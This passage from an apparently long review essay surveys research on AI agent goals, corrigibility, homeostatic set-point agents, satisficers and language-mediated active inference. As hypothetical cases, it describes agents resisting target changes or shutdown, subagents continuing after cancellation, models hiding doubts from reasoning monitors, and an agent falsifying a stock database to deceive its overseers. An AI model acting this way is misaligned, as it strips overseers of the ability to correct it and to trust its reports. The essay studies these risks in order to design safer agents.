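An AI agent has inborn variables only if somebody supplies them. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's distinction between natural things, whose ends come from within, and artefacts, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. An acorn grows into an oak by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Likewise, an AI system's ends come from its design, training and deployment. Fourie adds that people can impose different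 ends at different levels, which may conflict. A developer might train a model to be honest, a shop might prompt it to sell, and a customer might ask it whether the cheaper product is just as good.

So an agent may have several top targets rather than one, held in different places. The earlier experiments on goal drift are consistent with this, since a new system prompt redirected some models and not others.

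Two proposals would build acceptance of correction into the top goal itself instead of relying on subgoals to produce it. In Robert Wiblin's summary, the researcher Max Harms would train an AI to have corrigibility as its only objective, with no moral values of its own. Harms argues that any other top goal, even "make the world good", gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) instead proposes modifying almost any existing goal. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points if it keeps its present goal and 4 if its developers update it, so it has a reason to block the update. If accepting the update earns it the reward it would have expected from blocking the update at no cost, it gets 10 either way and gains nothing by resisting.

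### An agent that asks why

Unlike the trolley, which can't question why it should stop at 20 metres, a language model that reasons about its work can question its goals. Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that a sufficiently capable one probably will. He imagines a future agent evaluating a product. After sorting the reviews, it considers why it did so and recalls that the purpose was to compare the product with others. It then considers the reason for that comparison and arrives at the user's request. Usually it would go on to hand over the results, but the same habit of reasoning could lead it to question why it follows users' requests at all.

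One reply, which Yudkowsky made in 2001, is that an agent has no reason to change its top goal. An AI that wants to be friendly won't want to add unfriendly goals, because it will foresee that they lead to unfriendly results. Herd accepts that an agent won't fetch the coffee if it decides to do something else, but he distinguishes changing a goal from finding out what it is. A network's goals are implicit in its weights, and neither the model nor its developers can determine them precisely. An agent that misunderstands its goal is likely to fail to achieve it, so examining the goal makes sense even for an agent that intends to keep it.

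An agent that reasons about its goals could reach dangerous conclusions. It might decide that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended. But it might instead notice that it has been responding to earlier text in its context, and infer that it doesn't need people to supply that text. Or it might consider what its values would imply if it ran the world, a situation unlike anything in its training.

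Herd doubts that a kind model would reason its way to kind goals as most people do, because people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they think, and language models lack them. Training on long tasks should help, since an agent that abandons its task gets no reward. But he points out that this pressure fades once the model stops changing goals during training, so the model may end up only just stable enough for the situations that training included. The same training teaches the model to move between goals and subgoals, which is when it begins to question them. Developers could monitor the model's written reasoning, although a capable model might learn to leave its doubts out.

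Herd's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. By September 2025 he had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The closest one examined whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from subgoals to the goals above them. He also had one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, which could follow all of his arguments but needed a lot of prodding to discuss them in depth. At one point it suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. That could preserve good goals, but an agent that did it after reaching a bad conclusion would be much harder to correct.

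The argument shows that a top goal may not be stable even when no higher level sends it a new target, but it gives little basis for estimating how likely a harmful revision is.

### When values become simpler

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes one direction such revisions might take, in which an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare.

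The process trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, preserving one's existing values and goals. An AI that had learned to value emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these into a goal of gaining influence over people. One that valued obedience and human morality might end up wanting to do what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Ngo considers the second change helpful, but it still matters for corrigibility because the AI would then have a reason to refuse an order that it thought people in that setting wouldn't give.

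Systematization can turn an end into a means, the reverse of a subgoal stomp. For example, an agent that valued obedience for itself can come to value it as a means to something broader. The agent may still behave the same way, because obeying is still useful. Ngo compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. The change also weakens the case for friendly subgoals, since obedience as an instrumental goal is friendly only towards the goal it serves.

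Ngo gives several reasons to doubt the most extreme outcomes. An AI that was at all conservative would hesitate to adopt a value that seemed alien to it. Large networks also have less need than human brains to save space by simplifying. And training may instead make values more specific, which he calls value concretization. For example, if an AI that values resources in general is trained only in settings where money is the sole resource, it might keep just the narrower value. Concretization could even remove a hidden harmful goal that rarely affects behaviour, if acting on human values directly is simpler.

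He has no example of an AI's values changing in this way. The closest evidence he offers is grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training data suddenly gets much better at new examples, apparently because it has found a simpler solution. Grokking is a change in skill, and whether values change the same way is an open question.

### Managed and unmanaged subagents

If means can become ends and ends can become means, the two labels may not describe an agent's parts very well. In *managed vs unmanaged agency* (2026), the pseudonymous plex proposes asking instead how closely one part of an agent controls another.

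Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a subagent to get coffee. The coffee machine turns out to be broken, so the agent decides to have tea. A managed subagent then stops, while an unmanaged one keeps steering towards coffee and may interfere with the tea. Plex thinks agents behave like the unmanaged subagent by default, because they choose actions for their effects on the future, and being stopped would mean less coffee. The trolley's speed loop gave up its target without any management, but only because it doesn't model its own future.

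Plex suggests that minds have developed ways to control subagents. They might run a subagent within limits, stop it from considering certain options, monitor it or switch it off. Alternatively, they might trust subagents, choosing ones whose own values already make them honest and cooperative. According to plex, closely managed subagents are noticeably weaker, since blocking a few dangerous thoughts tends to block many useful ones. If so, AI systems under loose control would tend to outcompete those under tight control.

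This last claim rests mostly on plex's own observations, and it won't hold everywhere. One commenter points out that a specialist can be as useful to a company as its managers while having little say over the company's direction. Another found the account of the brain implausible. For delegated agents, however, the distinction describes a choice that designers make about whether a manager can stop a worker, read its reasoning or rewrite its instructions.

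Goals could also be arranged with none at the top. One commenter suggests that a group of goals could manage each other, which may describe Wentworth and Lorell's agent better than a hierarchy missing its top level. In the kitchen example, each chef would have some power to stop the others from using up the eggs. But mutual management protects only those who take part in it, so people would need to be securely included.

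One of the minimum requirements in an influential 2015 paper on corrigibility is that an agent must not create new incorrigible agents. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that this needn't be part of the definition, because developers can achieve it better by changing the model's end goals directly. A manager that wants its task done has good reason to create workers it can stop, but it only needs them to obey the manager. If a user cancels the task and the manager ignores the message or has already crashed, workers that take orders only from the manager will carry on.

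## Agents designed to hold set points instead of maximising

Worker agents that carry on after a user has cancelled a task are dangerous partly because their goal doesn't define when they have done enough. Some researchers want to give agents several targets that they can reach, much as an animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits through homeostasis. These researchers hope that a capable agent with such targets would stop acting once it had met them, as a thermostat does.

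### Rewarding a fall in error

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what to reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the animal's needs. Each need has a set point, and the animal's drive D is its overall distance from all of them:

D = (|e1|ⁿ + |e2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

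where e1 and e2 are the errors and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D.

Suppose an agent has targets of 10 for both food and water, and its levels are 4 for food and 8 for water. If n is 2 and m is 1, D is the sum of the squared errors, which is 36 + 4 = 40. One unit of food cuts D to 29, a reward of 11. One unit of water cuts it only to 37, a reward of 3, so the agent eats. The next three units of food earn 9, 7 and 5. Both levels are then 8, and one more unit of either would earn 3. Once both reach 10, another unit of either earns −1. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives a similar penalty for agents that act continuously. By contrast, an agent that earned 1 point for each unit of food and 1.1 for each unit of water would drink forever.

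When n is larger than m and both are above 1, the value of meeting one need also depends on the others. If n is 4 and m is 2, a unit of water at level 8 is worth 3 to an agent that has eaten enough, but only 0.2 to one whose food level is 4. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, report that animals show this kind of competition between needs.

The theory requires the agent to discount the future. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, the total discounted reward is

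D0 − (1 − γ)(D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + …)

where D0 is the drive at the start and D1, D2 and so on are the later values. Earning as much reward as possible is therefore the same as keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, only the first and last values matter. Going from a drive of 40 up to 400 and then down to 0 earns −360 + 400 = 40, as much as going straight to 0, although the detour might kill the animal. With γ at 0.9, the detour earns nothing and the direct route still earns 40.

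The agent also can't gain reward by starving itself to enjoy a meal. Raising its drive from 0 to 40 and then returning it to 0 earns −40 + 36 = −4. The florist's delivery robot lacked this protection because it earned points for holding a packed order.

Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that hold set points, including a real robot and simulated agents that learn from camera images and control continuous movements. In one system, separate sub-agents each learned to meet a single need and competed to choose the next action, which seemed to make learning more efficient in complex surroundings. These experiments show that agents can learn to meet several needs, but not whether such agents would let people correct them.

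### The case for several bounded targets

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that homeostatic goals would make AI agents safer. The proposed reward is

reward = −[w1(target1 − actual1)² + w2(target2 − actual2)² + …]

where the weights w set the importance of each goal. Because large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones, the agent can't make up for neglecting one goal by overdoing another. Too much of anything is also bad for its own sake. This is stricter than diminishing returns, under which a millionth paperclip is still worth a little. An agent asked for 100 paperclips should make roughly 100 and then, if its other targets are also met, do nothing.

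Pihlakas applies the same limit to safety. An agent with an unlimited safety goal might use all its resources to verify that it had never harmed anyone. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead of a set point for goals with no natural target, such as saving money.

This reward curbs the simplest kind of runaway behaviour, in which an agent pursues whichever goal is easiest, but it creates other problems, several of which Pihlakas acknowledges. An agent that balanced its needs at every moment would run back and forth between food and water and get too little of both. A target the agent can never reach will always be the furthest from being met, so it could absorb all the agent's effort unless the agent knows when to give up.

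Squared errors also favour compromise even when a compromise is useless. In the sepsis task, safety required treating at least 27 patients and the budget allowed at most 14. An agent that gave equal weight to its squared distance from each number would treat 20 or 21 and miss both targets.

An agent won't necessarily learn to follow a reward for holding a set point, and the language models in *BioBlue* often lost control when they had two levels to hold. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) offers simple grid worlds for testing whether agents can handle bounded goals.

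### One hundred items

An agent with a bounded goal may still put unbounded effort into it. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the probability that it has made exactly 100 items. After one count it is 99% sure, after a second 99.9%, and after a third 99.99%. It could also buy better scales, guard the stock and acquire more computers to look for mistakes. Each step adds less than the one before, but if nothing else matters to the agent, each is still worth taking. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to this agent even though it doesn't want more than 100 items.

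Pihlakas answers that other things should matter to the agent too. Suppose it also has a target for electricity, with a penalty of x² for using x units too many. If each extra unit spent on checking is worth 0.01 to the agent, it stops when the marginal penalty, 2x, reaches 0.01, which is 0.005 units above the target. A second target can therefore limit effort tightly, as long as it covers the resource the agent would use. If the agent can run its checks on somebody else's computers, and no target covers them, those checks incur no penalty.

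The agent might also write a helper program that pursues only the count, without limit, while the agent keeps its own needs in balance. Designers could hold the agent responsible for everything the helper does, but the agent would still ignore effects that it didn't foresee or that none of its targets covered.

A deadline helps in a different way. If the goal is to have 100 items at five o'clock, nothing the agent does after five can affect whether it succeeds. A goal of holding a level has no end point, so an agent told to keep the stock at 100 would treat a customer collecting the order as a disturbance and make another 100.

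A simple control loop doesn't have the checking problem, because it responds only to the error it senses now. The table compares it with the agent that maximizes the probability of having exactly 100 items.

| Situation | Control loop | Maximizing planner |
|---|---|---|
| The counter reads 100 | Stops | Counts again |
| The counter may be faulty | Stops | Buys a second counter |
| A thief is on the way | Waits, then replaces what is missing | Locks the door in advance |
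| Someone is about to change the target to 50 | Does nothing until the target changes | Tries to prevent the change |

The loop in the last row is harmless because it doesn't look ahead. But an agent that has to choose a boiler must look ahead, and once it scores imagined futures by how close they come to its set point, it is maximising that closeness, so the right-hand column applies.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes the same transition. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do this too,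 because its reward for an action included changes in drive over the following 24 hours.

These agents therefore act even when their present error is zero. They may increase an error now to reduce a larger one later. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point to help the immune system recover. An AI agent with this foresight could have good reason to stockpile resources while all its needs were met. Discounting future errors weakens that reason. With γ at 0.9, an error 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size. But an agent that discounts this steeply will also ignore harm that develops slowly.

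A designer could let a simple loop decide when the planner runs. The office agent would look for a better boiler only when the office was cold and stop once it was warm. This should prevent endless checking, though the planner might still choose something drastic during a cold spell. Training could also undermine this arrangement. If it rewards low error over months, an agent that starts planning before the office gets cold will score better than one that waits. Training therefore has to reward the agent for coming to rest, since set points alone don't ensure that it will.

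### Agents that settle for enough

Another way to limit effort is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may not remain one. Suppose it accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 9 paperclips. A maximiser would do at least as well as the satisficer, so turning itself into a maximiser is an acceptable plan. It may also be the easiest plan, because the maximiser can work out the details.

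A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to become a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects an average of 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect an average of 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming one before the show starts.

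Others replied that Sally could commit to a whole strategy in advance, including turning down the 9. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies already behaves like a maximizer in cases like this. Another commenter suggested building the limit into the utility function, so that 9 and 10 paperclips would be worth the same. In Armstrong's terms, that agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so the problem of endless counting returns.

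The word "want" in the title "Satisficers want to become maximisers" is slightly too strong, because a satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason to become a maximiser. But it also has no reason to avoid becoming one, or to avoid building a maximising helper and leaving it running.

The agent's behaviour also depends on what the "good enough" threshold applies to. If it applies to the expected number of paperclips, the agent will accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the average is 10. If each outcome counts for at most 9 before averaging, the agent will reject that gamble.

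Some designs give the agent a reason not to maximize. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) considers agents that maximize f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f is some function. Suppose U is the number of paperclips and f is highest when the expected number is 9. A maximizer that could make 10 would overshoot, so this agent would do worse by becoming one. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* similarly studies agents that try to make the expected value of a variable equal a target. If one plan yields 8 paperclips and another yields 10, such an agent can meet a target of 9 by tossing a coin between them. But a coin toss between 18 paperclips and none also averages 9, so the target alone doesn't rule out extreme plans.

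In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an argument that would count against all these designs. It holds that if an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that is certain to lose it something it values. Sophisticated agents would avoid such losses, so they would probably be maximizers. Even if this is right, they could maximize many different things. A utility function that peaks at 9 paperclips protects an agent from these trades as well as one that keeps rising with every extra paperclip. The argument therefore counts against the agent that tosses coins to hit an average, but not against set points in general. Designers would be left with the agent that maximizes its closeness to a target, which is the one that keeps counting its paperclips.

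### Changing the reading

The heating agent's false reading came from outside, from an ice pack on the thermometer, but a planner could falsify its own sensor reading on purpose. If 40 items are missing from stock, making them might take 40 hours, while changing the number in the stock database would take a second. Either action brings the sensed error to zero.

Animals have a milder form of this problem. Eating changes blood sugar only minutes or hours later, so an animal can't wait for the change before deciding when to stop. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) argue that animals rely on earlier signals, such as a full stomach, that predict the change. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive. Very tasty food can make the estimate wrong, which is how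 they explain some overeating.

In active inference, an agent can reduce prediction error by choosing what to sense. For a hungry person, this usually means finding food, but a stock-keeping agent could do it by looking only at the full shelves. One commenter on Armstrong's satisficers described an extreme case in which an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold could reach the threshold once and then blind itself, so that no new evidence can lower its estimate.

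The obvious remedy is to give the agent a target for the actual stock instead of the database count. An agent that has a target of 100 real items and a decent model of its surroundings can predict that editing the database won't change what is on the shelves, so it has no reason to edit it. Training an agent to have that target is difficult. If the reward depends on the database, aiming for 100 real items and aiming for a database count of 100 earn the same reward until the agent has a chance to tamper. Extra sensors make tampering harder, especially if the agent can't reach them.

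Tampering also deceives the people in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to have working sensors and be able to change their goals. The paper lists several ways sensing can fail, including bias, measurements that are too coarse or too late, and complete breakdown. If the stockroom manager reads the same database as the agent, a false entry will satisfy both. The manager then loses control of the stock without the agent gaining any power, and an agent well short of superintelligence could cause this.

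### Changing the target

Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more easily than maximizers do. Homeostatic agents would be designed to assume that their targets may change, so they would have less reason to plan for the distant future. Once they had met their targets, they would also have no strong incentive to stop people from setting new ones.

A simple control loop has no reason to resist a change to its set point, because it makes no plans about its set point. Whether a planning agent has a reason depends on how it scores the future. Suppose the target is 100 items, the agent has made 60, and the user is thinking of lowering the target to 60. If the agent scores the future by its current target, the change would leave it 40 items short, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It would still have a reason if it had already made all 100, because it would foresee the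 user ordering it to get rid of 40.

If the agent instead scores the future by whatever target is in force at the time, it has a reason to talk the user into a target of 60, because that would remove its error immediately. Pihlakas wants agents that neither resist changes to their targets nor induce them, and accepts that the details still need working out and testing.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that are indifferent to changes in their utility function. Such an agent maximizes one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. This design would remove the stock agent's incentives to do either. But the indifference covers only the kinds of change that the designers programmed the agent to accept. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the means of correction working, so if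 the button for changing its target broke, it wouldn't report the fault, though it wouldn't sabotage the repair.

### Active inference in plain language

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes a more ambitious design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The system is a hierarchy of language-model agents, each of which keeps its beliefs and its preferences as separate pieces of text. Higher agents send preferences to lower ones, starting with human values at the top, and the more precise a preference is, the more strongly it constrains the lower agent. Lower agents report their prediction errors to higher ones.

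The language model estimates free energy by reasoning in words about two equivalent formulas until both lead to the same conclusion. Wen calls this a check on the reasoning. It could catch an inconsistency, but a model that starts from a false belief about the world could reach the same wrong answer with both formulas.

Wen gives several reasons to expect such a system to be safer than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. People could read what each agent believes and wants. Mistakes in a lower agent could not spread unless a higher one approved them. The agents would also learn to limit their own effort. In Wen's example, an agent that has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens on a puzzle sets it aside and moves on to the next.

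The first reason is the most attractive, but it holds only if the written preferences govern what the agents do. HiPER's training didn't guarantee this for subgoals. Wen raises the same concern about a rival approach, warning that models may learn to produce safe-sounding text unconnected to their behaviour. Wen suggests that active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees, but language models would write the text in that system too, so the guarantees would apply only if the models minimized free energy. The second reason depends on higher agents recognizing mistakes. Wen expects the agents to learn the limit on effort, so it isn't yet a safeguard.

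Wen also argues that the drive to minimise surprise makes agents corrigible, but the same drive could make them resist correction. An agent that confidently predicts it will finish its task can reduce its prediction error by ignoring an order to stop. Whether it obeys depends on the preferences and precisions it has been given, just as a reinforcement learner's behaviour depends on its rewards.

The design could become less safe when prediction errors persist, because a high-level agent then creates new agents with different preferences and beliefs. This resembles reorganisation in perceptual control theory, which can remove an error by dropping an important goal. Wen suggests giving the system initial prompts with safety constraints it can't change, which would help if the constraints covered every new agent.

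Wen doesn't claim that the design escapes instrumental convergence. Wen predicts that agents will form coalitions, bargain for resources and try to preserve themselves, and recommends watching how agents behave when they are about to be phased out. Wen hopes that these tendencies will be visible in the text and that records of each agent's performance will restrain them.

Wen describes the work as conceptual, and none of it has been tested. The proposed experiments would use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, to measure how well the agents respond to feedback during a task, how far they drift from their original constraints, and how easily people can follow their reasoning. Wen also concedes that reasoning in words may require too much computation and may be less transparent than it looks.

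The experiments would need to compare active-inference agents with ordinary language-model agents that had the same prompts, memory and safety constraints. If both kinds of agent stopped equally often when a user cancelled a task halfway through, the stopping would be due to the prompts and constraints rather than active inference.
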